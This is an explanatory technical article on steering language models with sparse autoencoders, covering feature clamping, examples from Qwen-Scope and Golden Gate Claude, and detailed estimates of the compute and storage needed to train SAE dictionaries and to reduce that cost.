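# Practical limits on steering language models with sparse autoencoders: training cost, model-specific dictionaries and access to the forward pass

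## How is a model's behaviour changed through its internal activations?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone who can change these numbers while the model runs can change what it writes. Researchers call this steering. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps them choose what to change. It is a second, simpler network that breaks the activations into thousands of components called features, many of which match something a person can name, such as a language, a landmark or a literary style. Turning a feature up or down pushes the text toward or away from that thing.

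The two more familiar ways to change a model's behaviour are fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its parameters (the stored numbers that define it), and prompting, which changes the input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies steering as a third kind of adaptation, which leaves the parameters and input unchanged and which the user can switch off at once.

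### One token through the model

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector is called the embedding. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, it has 5,120 numbers and passes through 64 layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back, so the last layer's output is the embedding plus the updates from all the layers. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer for a given token is the activation that most SAE work uses.

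Layers also bring in information from other tokens, but only earlier ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences that both begin "The bar", one about closing time and one about metal. The model's activations at "bar" are the same in both, because the words that settle the meaning come later. Since later tokens draw on earlier ones, a steering change at one token can influence every token after it.

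After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run, from input tokens to next-token probabilities, is called a forward pass. A 500-token reply takes about 500 forward passes, so anyone steering the whole reply has to intervene repeatedly as it grows.

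### Breaking an activation into features

Each of the 5,120 numbers tends to respond to several unrelated things rather than to one concept. The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, so that moving along the direction means more of the concept. The second, superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from unlabelled activations.

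It has two parts. Given an activation $x$, the encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, is its direction. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. Together, the directions form the dictionary, and the number of features is its width.

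Training pulls in two directions. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ should lie close to $x$, and few features should be active at once. Without the second demand, an SAE with more features than dimensions could copy its input perfectly and find nothing a person could interpret. A common loss therefore adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

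$\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts, and developers differ on the penalty $S$. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) sums the strengths of the active features, each multiplied by the length of the feature's direction. Without that multiplication, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, leaving the output unchanged. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google, 2025) instead penalises the number of active features and gives each feature a threshold below which its strength becomes zero. A third design replaces the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With thresholds or top-k, deciding whether a feature is active interferes less with estimating its strength than under the first penalty.

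SAEs vary widely in width, the number of features they contain. The SAE for one layer of Qwen3.5-27B has 81,920 features, sixteen times the length of the vector it rebuilds, and exactly 50 are active on any token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, though, meaning that they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to about a third unexplained.

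### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Every later layer then works from $h'$ instead of $h$.

Clamping instead fixes the feature at a chosen value $c$, whatever its strength was. Jørgensen and Hansen, following Templeton and colleagues, do this in steps. They run the encoder to get $z$, and they record the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, $e = h - \hat{x}(z)$. They then set the strength of the chosen feature $f$ to $c$, leave the other strengths alone, decode, and add $e$ back. The last step matters, because without it the model would continue from the SAE's imperfect copy and lose everything the dictionary misses. Working through the algebra gives

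$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\, d_f$$

so clamping is also an addition, but one whose size changes from token to token. It needs the encoder on every token. Adding a fixed multiple needs only one column of the decoder.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a dictionary has three features: "Chinese text" with direction (1, 0), "English text" with direction (0, 1), and a third with direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder multiplies the activation by these directions, without biases, and a top-k rule keeps only the largest product. If the activation is (3, 1), the products are 3, 1 and 2.6, so only the Chinese feature stays active, at strength 3. The decoder rebuilds (3, 0), and the missing part $e$ is (0, 1).

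Suppose also that this is the last layer and that only two next tokens are possible, a Chinese word whose score is the first number and an English word whose score is twice the second. The scores are 3 and 2, and softmax gives the Chinese word a probability of 73%. Now steer:

| Intervention | New activation | Scores (Chinese, English) | Probability of the Chinese word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 3, 2 | 73% |
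| Add −2 times the Chinese direction | (1, 1) | 1, 2 | 27% |
| Clamp the Chinese feature to 0 | (0, 1) | 0, 2 | 12% |

At another token the activation might be (0.5, 2). The English feature wins there, and the Chinese feature has strength zero. Clamping it to zero changes nothing. Adding −2 times its direction gives (−1.5, 2), a hard shove away from Chinese at a point where there was hardly any to remove. (The leftover 0.5 sits in $e$, where the clamp can't reach it.)

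In a real model, it is difficult to choose how strong the push should be. A push that is too weak has no visible effect, and one that is too strong produces repetitive nonsense. Whether a push is strong depends on the size of the activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that activations in a Qwen model had an average length of 1,577 for prompt tokens and about 840 for the tokens the model generated. A push of 1,000 is therefore less than two thirds the size of a typical activation in the prompt, but larger than a typical activation in the reply. The suitable strength also differs between features. Jørgensen and Hansen tried clamp values from 100 to 575 on Gemma 2, an open Google model, and chose one separately for each feature because they did not expect a single value to suit them all.

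### Two cases from Qwen-Scope

Training produces features as numbered columns without names, so a developer has to find the right one before steering with it. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), the paper that accompanies a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes two ways to search. The developer can collect examples with and without some property, run both groups through the encoder and look for the features whose average strength differs most. Alternatively, the developer can gather the passages that activate each feature most strongly and have another language model briefly describe what they share.

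In the team's first case, a Qwen3 model received a prompt in English and switched to Chinese partway through its answer, an error known as code-switching. The team ranked the features by how strongly they were active on the faulty response and found a Chinese-language feature, number 6159, high on the list. When they suppressed it during generation, the model answered in English throughout.

In the second case, the model was working normally, continuing a story in modern Chinese, when the team increased the activation of feature 36398, which they associate with classical Chinese. The prompt contained no instruction about style, but the continuation moved to a classical literary style while still following the direction of the story.

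These are single demonstrations, and the team doesn't report a layer, strength or success rate for either. The same paper has better evidence for the language feature. Across five models, the encoder's raw value for the Chinese feature rose over the tokens before an unwanted language switch and peaked at the switch. When the team subtracted the feature's direction from the residual stream at the final layer, on the token just before the switch, fewer responses switched language, and larger subtractions had larger effects. Subtracting a feature for an irrelevant language did almost nothing, so the reduction is hard to attribute to the size of the disturbance alone.

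Other results in the paper suggest limits to this kind of control. The team found features that drive endless repetition in Qwen3-8B. Raising them made normal outputs repeat, and suppressing them reduced the looping. But the same features were also active during legitimate repetition, such as when a user had asked the model to repeat a question, so suppressing them in all cases could plausibly impair that too. The team also tried using steering to generate better answers for training, but abandoned the approach. Steering alone did not produce correct answers on tasks that need precise multi-step reasoning, and it could make the text less fluent. Steering a feature apparently changes the language or style of an answer much more easily than it makes the answer correct.

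### Steering vectors from contrasting examples

The formula $h' = h + \alpha d$ works with any direction, and $d$ need not come from a dictionary. In a method called Activation Addition, which Ostermann and colleagues describe, a developer runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Later versions average over many examples:

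$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ on examples with the property}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ on examples without it})$$

The result is a steering vector. Computing it takes a handful of forward passes and no SAE, but it captures only the property the developer chose the examples to illustrate, along with anything else that happens to differ between the two groups. Dictionary training, by contrast, produces thousands of directions without anyone specifying their purpose in advance, and the developer searches among them afterwards.

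Steering vectors and SAE directions are easy to confuse because developers can use contrasting examples to find both. A steering vector is the difference between the model's activations on those examples, whereas in a dictionary search the examples only help developers select a direction that the SAE has already learned. Researchers disagree about which kind steers better.

### Who can reach the activations

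All of this requires access to the model's forward pass. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, getting that access takes a few lines of code. The model card that Qwen published with its SAE for Qwen3.5-27B includes an example that loads the model and attaches a hook, a function that runs each time a chosen layer finishes. The hook copies the residual stream, and the SAE's encoder converts the copy into feature strengths. The same hook could steer the model if it returned a changed vector.

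An API-only model runs on its provider's machines, and outsiders can only send inputs and receive outputs. The provider can still steer the model through its activations, as with an open-weight model. Anthropic demonstrated this publicly in May 2024 with *Golden Gate Claude*. It turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, and the replies began to focus on the bridge. Visitors could talk to the altered model but couldn't pick a different feature or set the feature's strength, because exchanging text with a model doesn't give access to its residual stream.

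Steering with an SAE requires three things. Someone must have trained a dictionary for the layer being changed. That dictionary must also fit the model that is running. Matching dimensions are necessary, since an encoder for vectors of 5,120 numbers can't accept a vector of 4,096, but they aren't sufficient. Finally, the person steering must be able to read activations and write them back during the forward pass.

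## How much compute and storage does it take to train a dictionary?

Training a dictionary for one layer of a mid-sized model takes a few thousandths of one percent of the compute used to train the model itself. In 2024, though, Google used the equivalent of about 15% of one model's training compute on dictionaries for that model and two others in the same family. These figures differ so much because the total compute depends mostly on how much of the model the dictionaries cover and how many versions of each the developer trains.

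### One harvest, many training runs

Training begins with a harvest. The developer runs the finished language model over a large body of text and saves its activations, and the SAE then trains on those activations alone. The language model's own parameters stay fixed. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, divide the total compute accordingly:

$$\text{cost} = A + L \cdot T$$

$A$ is the compute for harvesting the activations, $T$ is the compute for training one SAE, and $L$ is the number of layers. $A$ is counted once because a single forward pass computes the activations of every layer. $T$ is multiplied by $L$ because each layer normally gets its own SAE.

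The formula counts one SAE per layer, but developers often train more. A layer has two main parts: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (or MLP), which processes each token separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several sites where an SAE can attach: the residual stream, the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP, and the neurons inside the MLP. Each extra site needs another SAE and another set of stored activations.

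Developers also train dictionaries of several widths for the same site, because wider dictionaries make finer distinctions. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. $T$ grows in proportion to the width, since the encoder and the decoder each hold one vector per feature.

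Nobody knows the right number of active features per token, so developers repeat the training at several sparsity levels. Google's first suite covers more than 400 combinations of site and width, with about five sparsity levels each, for a total of more than 2,000 SAEs. Extra widths and sparsity levels can reuse the same harvested activations, but each adds a full training run.

The last multiplier is the amount of text, which raises both $A$ and $T$. Ghilardi and colleagues used 1 billion tokens per SAE on small research models. Google used 4 to 16 billion, using the most for its widest dictionaries. OpenAI used 40 billion for its largest dictionary on GPT-4.

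### An estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer has a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, roughly the shape of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The developer trains one SAE with 131,072 features on the residual stream at each layer, using 1 billion tokens. The figures that follow are rough estimates based on these assumptions, not published figures.

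The compute estimates rest on two rules of thumb. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The encoder and decoder each hold 4,096 × 131,072 numbers, so one SAE has about 1.07 billion parameters. Ghilardi and colleagues give the same count for Llama 3.1 8B. The costs are then:

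$$A \approx 2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} = 1.6 \times 10^{19}$$

$$T \approx 6 \times (1.07 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} = 6.4 \times 10^{18}$$

$$A + 32\,T \approx 1.6 \times 10^{19} + 2.1 \times 10^{20} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{20}$$

Pretraining the model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Training all 32 dictionaries therefore takes roughly 0.03% as much compute as pretraining. It takes so little because the dictionaries train on 15,000 times fewer tokens, even though together they have 34 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model.

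The split in compute between harvesting activations and training SAEs depends on the number of layers covered. For a single layer, harvesting takes two and a half times as much compute as training the SAE, though a developer who needs only a middle layer can stop each forward pass there and save about half of the harvesting compute. For all 32 layers, SAE training takes more than 90% of the total.

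Storage is harder to manage than compute. At two bytes per number, 1 billion activations of 4,096 numbers each take up about 8 terabytes (TB) for one site in the model. That is about 2,000 times the size of the text that produced them, which fits in about 4 gigabytes.

The table applies the multipliers one after another, keeping the width at 131,072 features.

| Coverage | SAEs | Tokens | Operations | Share of pretraining | Stored activations |
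|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 1 | 1 billion | 2.2 × 10^19 | 0.003% | 8 TB |
| Residual stream, all 32 layers | 32 | 1 billion | 2.2 × 10^20 | 0.03% | 260 TB |
| Three sites in every layer | 96 | 1 billion | 6.3 × 10^20 | 0.09% | 790 TB |
| The same at five sparsity levels | 480 | 1 billion | 3.1 × 10^21 | 0.4% | 790 TB |
| The same with more text | 480 | 8 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | 3.5% | 6,300 TB |

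Training the dictionary in the bottom row takes over a hundred times as much compute as training the one in the second row, for the same model and the same width. All these figures are probably too low for a real project because they leave out failed runs, trial runs to find good settings, and the time hardware spends waiting for data. However, they also assume the software multiplies every number in the dictionary on every token, which better code can avoid.

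### Dictionaries that span several layers

A model may spread one feature over several layers, and SAEs that each cover one layer can then give an incomplete picture of it. Some researchers try to fix this with multi-layer dictionaries, which handle the layers together but take considerable resources to train. In the two kinds that McDougall and colleagues trained for *Gemma Scope 2*, each feature reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct the activity at that layer and later ones.

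Such a feature needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. With $n$ features starting at each of $L$ layers and $d$ numbers per activation, the parameter counts are:

$$\text{encoder} = L\,n\,d \qquad\qquad \text{decoder} = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,n\,d$$

The fraction counts the pairs of layers in which the second is the same as or later than the first, and the 8-billion-parameter model has 528 of them. The decoder alone would have about 280 billion parameters and the whole dictionary about 300 billion, compared with 34 billion for 32 separate SAEs. If the model had 64 layers, the decoder would be almost four times as large. The compute for a naive implementation grows in the same way, because each training step multiplies through all of those parameters.

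McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute by skipping the decoder directions of inactive features. Only a few features are active on any token, so the compute then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The parameters still have to be held in memory, and the team split them across many devices. Even so, the team trained dictionaries spanning all layers only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For every model size, it also trained dictionaries spanning four layers.

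Researchers mainly use multi-layer dictionaries to trace how a model computes something from one layer to the next. Steering by adding a direction at one site doesn't require them, so a developer who only wants to steer can avoid the quadratic scaling.

### What Google's two suites cost

Covering a whole model with ordinary single-layer SAEs takes many of them. Google's first suite, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, July 2024), covers three sites in every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of the 27B model. The team wanted other researchers to be able to follow a computation through the whole model, which a dictionary for one layer doesn't allow.

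The two published figures for the compute used to train the Gemma Scope dictionaries agree, though they are given as shares of different models' training compute. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of that of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. At six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, took about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. Gemma 2 9B, trained on about 8 trillion tokens, took about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$. A fifth of the first total is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and 15% of the second is $6.5 \times 10^{22}$.

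The 15% figure is an inexact comparison because the numerator includes dictionaries for the 2B, 9B and 27B models, while the denominator omits the compute a larger model used to generate training targets for Gemma 2 9B.

Much of the compute went to training dictionaries of the same width at many sites. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so three sites per layer make 126 sites, and the team trained dictionaries with 131,072 features at several sparsity levels for each one. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE of this width in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. If each site had five sparsity levels, the team needed 630 such runs, which would take eight chips about 21 months and account for over 40% of the suite's total compute. Each dictionary with a million features was eight times as wide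 and trained on twice as many tokens, so it took about 16 times as much compute, and the team trained these at only three layers per model.

The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 petabytes (PB), at four bytes per number. One site of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens. Reading the data fast enough was also difficult. An SAE is so shallow that it finishes each training step quickly, and a single run on Gemma 2 9B had to read more than 1 gibibyte per second from disk to avoid waiting for data. The team built shared servers so that several training runs could use the data from each read.

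Lieberum and colleagues kept the activations because they calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them a second time. Keeping them also let the team retrain at new sparsity levels at any time. They say that generating activations during training makes more sense when disk space is short, disks are slow, or the developer already knows exactly which settings to train.

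For *Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 PB of data, nearly five times as much as for the first suite, and trained more than 1 trillion parameters in total. The increase came partly from covering every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, up to 27B. The first suite covered only three layers of its 27B model.

The full-coverage SAEs come in two widths and two sparsity levels at three sites per layer, for a total of 744 across the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. The team also adapted each one to the chat version of the model, which brings the total to 1,488 for this model size alone. That count excludes the additional widths at four selected layers and the multi-layer dictionaries. Training compute can't be calculated from storage and parameter counts alone, since it also depends on how many tokens each run used.

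### Harvesting from a trillion-parameter model

The largest Gemma 3 model is still small compared with the strongest open-weight models. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying the internals of AI models, describes collecting activations from one of these, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. It considers tens of millions of tokens enough to train a useful SAE on a smaller model, but expects to need billions for a model this size, because the larger model encodes more concepts and finer distinctions between them.

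At 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as a naive speed, the harvest would have taken about a year. To go faster, the company used SGLang, an open-source inference engine, which is software that companies use to serve a model to many users at once. Engines of this kind owe their speed to several techniques that get in the way of saving activations:

- SGLang merges tokens from unrelated documents into one long strip to keep the GPUs busy. The saved activations arrive in the same strip, and something has to record which document and position each one came from.
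- It also cuts long documents into chunks and processes them in separate forward passes, so the activations for one document can arrive in several pieces.
- Kimi K2 is too big for one GPU, and Goodfire ran it across eight. Saving activations on all eight at the wrong moment gives eight partial results, and saving them at a later moment gives eight copies of the same thing.
- To save time, engines often record a fixed sequence of GPU operations in advance and replay it. A hook that saves activations only under certain conditions doesn't fit easily into a fixed sequence.

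Goodfire avoided some of these problems by narrowing the task. A model first reads the prompt, processing many tokens in parallel, and then writes its reply one token at a time, which is much slower. Goodfire fed in complete texts as prompts, including replies the model had already written, so every token went through the faster reading phase. It could do without the prerecorded sequences because they mainly help with the writing phase. It also read the residual stream just after the feed-forward network had added its contribution, when the eight GPUs had already combined their results.

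The other problem was saving the activations to disk without slowing the engine down by making the GPUs wait after every forward pass. Goodfire's software copies each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory so the model can keep running. A separate process moves the copy to ordinary memory, and another sorts the activations back into their original documents, compresses them and writes them to disk.

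With this setup, a node of eight GPUs collected activations for 14,000 tokens per second. Ten nodes finished in about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, and the compressed activations took up about 33 TB. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. The company then trained an SAE on the data and used the SAE's features to steer the model's reasoning while the model was generating it.

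The six hours cover only $A$, not SAE training, and the GPU-hours exclude engineering time. Still, 480 GPU-hours is low for a model with over a hundred times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter example. One reason is that Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 32 billion of its parameters on any one token. By the two-operations rule, the harvest took about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations. That is 12 times as many as for the smaller model, because Kimi K2 uses four times as many parameters on each token and Goodfire ran it on three times as much text.

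These numbers imply that each GPU managed about $10^{14}$ useful operations per second. At that speed, running 8 billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B would take roughly 400 GPU-hours, or $1,200 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Storing the resulting 100 tebibytes of activations for one site in the cloud would cost about $2,200 a month, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month. A group that rents its hardware may well find it cheaper to generate the activations again than to keep them for long. Google's calculation in favor of storage reflects its own infrastructure and probably doesn't apply to everyone.

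### How many features are there to find?

A developer can choose the dictionary's width, but two projects from 2024 suggest that it must be very wide to include a feature for everything the model represents.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues first trained many small SAEs to learn how best to use a given amount of compute, which grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The error fell smoothly as compute increased, and the best results came from raising both numbers, with features growing slightly faster than steps. The share of dead, and so wasted, features also rose with dictionary size, from about 2% in the smallest of the three dictionaries to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size and left the units off some of its graphs, so outsiders can't calculate the training cost.

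*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, which had 16 million features. The team trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens, all taken from a single layer five sixths of the way through the model, and kept dead features to 7%. A dictionary of that size needs 32 billion parameters for every thousand numbers in the activation, and the team had to split it into 512 parts to train it. They ran out of compute before the error stopped falling.

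Neither dictionary was close to complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Steering usually avoids this loss because it either adds back the part of the activation that the SAE missed or never replaces the activation. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), says that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may require billions or trillions of features.

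Templeton and colleagues offer a reason for numbers this large. They checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own feature, and compared this with how often each one's name appears in text. Common words nearly always had a feature, and a word was more likely than not to have one if it appeared more than about once per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of features that weren't dead. If this pattern holds, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion such features.

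A wider dictionary takes more compute per token and also needs more tokens. If an SAE has to encounter each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of features, and compute grows with the square of the number of features. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4. The tokens needed for convergence grew as the number of features to the power 0.65, so compute grew to the power 1.65, and doubling the width took about three times as much compute. They also point out that tokens can't keep growing more slowly than features forever, because each feature would eventually receive almost no training data.

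These two growth rates give a rough range for the 8-billion-parameter model. Assume that 1 billion tokens are enough for 131,072 features, and extend a single layer's dictionary to 1 billion features:

| Growth in tokens | Parameters in the SAE | Tokens needed | Operations | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width to the power 0.65 | 8.2 trillion | 330 billion | 1.6 × 10^25 | 23 times |
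| In proportion to width | 8.2 trillion | 7.6 trillion | 3.7 × 10^26 | 520 times |

The range is wide and comes from a long extrapolation, but even the lower figure, which covers only one layer out of 32, is far more than it took to train the model. This fits with the view of Templeton and colleagues, who think they may be orders of magnitude short of the full set of features. They expect finding every feature in every layer to take much more compute than training the model did, and conclude that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

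Steering rarely requires a complete list of features. To stop a model from switching into Chinese, a developer needs a feature for Chinese, which is common in text and so among the first things a dictionary learns. A dictionary may still capture a rare concept without a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues note that a model can refer to something specific through a combination of broader features, such as one for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State. It is less clear whether a developer can steer precisely with such a combination.

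The budget a group needs therefore depends on its goal. At the speed of Goodfire's harvest and $3 per GPU-hour, a dictionary for one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 60 GPU-hours, or less than $200. Dictionaries for the residual stream at every layer take about 600 GPU-hours, or under $2,000. A university lab could afford that even if the real cost is several times higher. A suite like the first Gemma Scope would take about 180,000 GPU-hours, or over $500,000, and storing all of its activations in the cloud at $20 per terabyte would add about $450,000 a month. Few groups outside the large AI companies can spend that much on dictionaries. With the methods of 2024, a complete list of features would have been too expensive even for the companies that train the models.

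## How far can the training cost be reduced?

Researchers have found ways to lower every term of the cost formula $A + L \cdot T$. Several save about half the compute, but most of the evidence comes from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. A developer who needs a dictionary for only one narrow task can save far more by training it on much less text.

Goodfire lowered $A$ by harvesting activations from Kimi K2 faster. But when a developer trains SAEs on every layer, that training takes most of the compute, so the larger savings have to come from reducing $L$ and $T$.

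### One dictionary for several layers

Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, so Ghilardi and colleagues lower $L$ with Group-SAE, which sorts the layers into groups and trains one SAE per group.

The method groups layers by the angle between their activations, averaged over 10 million tokens. A feature's strength depends on how closely the activation points in the feature's direction, so layers whose activations point the same way tend to activate the same features. The algorithm starts with every layer in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by their least similar layers. The final number of groups is the smallest that keeps the largest distance within each group, averaged across groups, below 0.2 on a scale where 1 means opposite directions. This threshold was chosen because reconstruction worsened faster above that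 value.

Each group's SAE trains on 1 billion activations, as many as an ordinary SAE, but each activation comes from a randomly chosen layer in the group. With $G$ groups the cost is $A + G \cdot T$, which saves this share of the total:

$$\text{saving} = \frac{(L - G)\,T}{A + L\,T}$$

The team tested the method on Pythia, a family of small open models built for research. They also tried using the same reduced budget to train a narrower SAE for every layer.

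| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute saved | Variance unexplained, grouped | Variance unexplained, narrower SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 10.8% | 11.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 18.2% | 18.8% |

(The groups leave out the last layer, whose activations differ too much from the others.)

Grouping layers leaves about 1.5 percentage points more variance unexplained than training a separate full-width SAE for each layer. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised its prediction loss by about 6%, roughly 0.6 points more than with separate SAEs. The features were about as easy to interpret as those from separate SAEs. The clustering seems to matter less than the grouping, since evenly spaced groups came close to the clustered ones on most measures and preserved the smallest model's predictions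 slightly better.

For the 8-billion-parameter example, 16 groups instead of 32 layers would save

$$\frac{16 \times 6.4 \times 10^{18}}{2.2 \times 10^{20}} \approx 46\%$$

or a little under $900 of GPU time. Storage could matter more. If the developer picks the layer for each token before harvesting, each group needs only one activation per token, and the stored data falls from 260 TB to about 130 TB. At $20 per terabyte, that saves $2,600 a month. Someone who steers at a single layer saves nothing, because $L$ is already 1.

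### Starting from a smaller model's dictionary

SAE training normally starts from random weights. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) lower $T$ by starting from an SAE already trained on a smaller model of the same family.

They first learn two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset. One map turns the small model's activation for a token into an estimate of the larger model's activation for the same token, and the other goes the opposite way. Training also penalises the maps if going up and back down doesn't return the original activation. The team then translates the SAE. If $P_{\uparrow}$ is the matrix of the upward map, each decoder direction becomes

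$$d_i' = P_{\uparrow}\, d_i$$

and the encoder changes in a similar way through the downward map. The result fits the larger model's dimensions without any further SAE training.

The translated SAE is a poor dictionary before further training. In the translation from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the share of variance unexplained rose from 21% to 42%, partly because the 2B model has 2,304 numbers per activation and the 9B model has 3,584, so the translated directions can't span the larger space. The translated SAE works much better as a starting point for training. Going from Pythia 70M to 160M, the team reached about 90% of variance explained with 30 to 50% less compute than training from scratch, including the compute for the maps. The team repeated this experiment on GPT-2 small and medium, but not on Gemma.

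The saving applies only if the smaller model's SAE already exists. By the team's estimates, training that SAE takes about two thirds as much compute as training the larger model's SAE from scratch. A developer who had to train both would use more compute than by training only the larger model's SAE from scratch. The method suits someone who wants SAEs for several sizes of a model anyway, or who can download the smaller model's SAE.

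Some features also transfer badly. To find out which, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They classed a feature as structural if it stayed active across the rewrites, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and as semantic otherwise. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. The team suggests that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings.

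Steering vectors for languages showed a similar split. A German vector transferred from Gemma 2 2B made the 9B model answer in German on 83% of prompts, close to the 85% for a vector computed on the 9B model itself. For Swedish the figures were 31% and 79%, and for Estonian 0% and 36%. Vectors for languages that are more common in web text generally transferred better. Further training can repair an SAE feature that transfers badly, but starting from a transferred SAE presumably saves the least training on rare and specific features.

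### Cheaper arithmetic

A top-k SAE has to multiply the activation by every encoder direction to find out which features are strongest. Two designs lower $T$ by avoiding some of that work:

- *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the dictionary into as many as 128 smaller SAEs and sends each activation to just one of them. This cuts the operations per activation by up to 128 times. At equal compute the design reconstructs activations better than a top-k SAE, but at equal width it does worse.
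- *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) forms features by combining two shorter lists. With lists of 4 and 8, for example, the encoder computes 12 products and combines them in pairs to get 32 features.

Another option is to store the numbers with fewer bits. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, Goodfire) compared eleven ways of doing this on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. The largest memory saving comes from the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter. With 16-bit parameters and an 8-bit optimizer state, training a dictionary of 262,144 features used 45% as much memory and was 1.41 times as fast.

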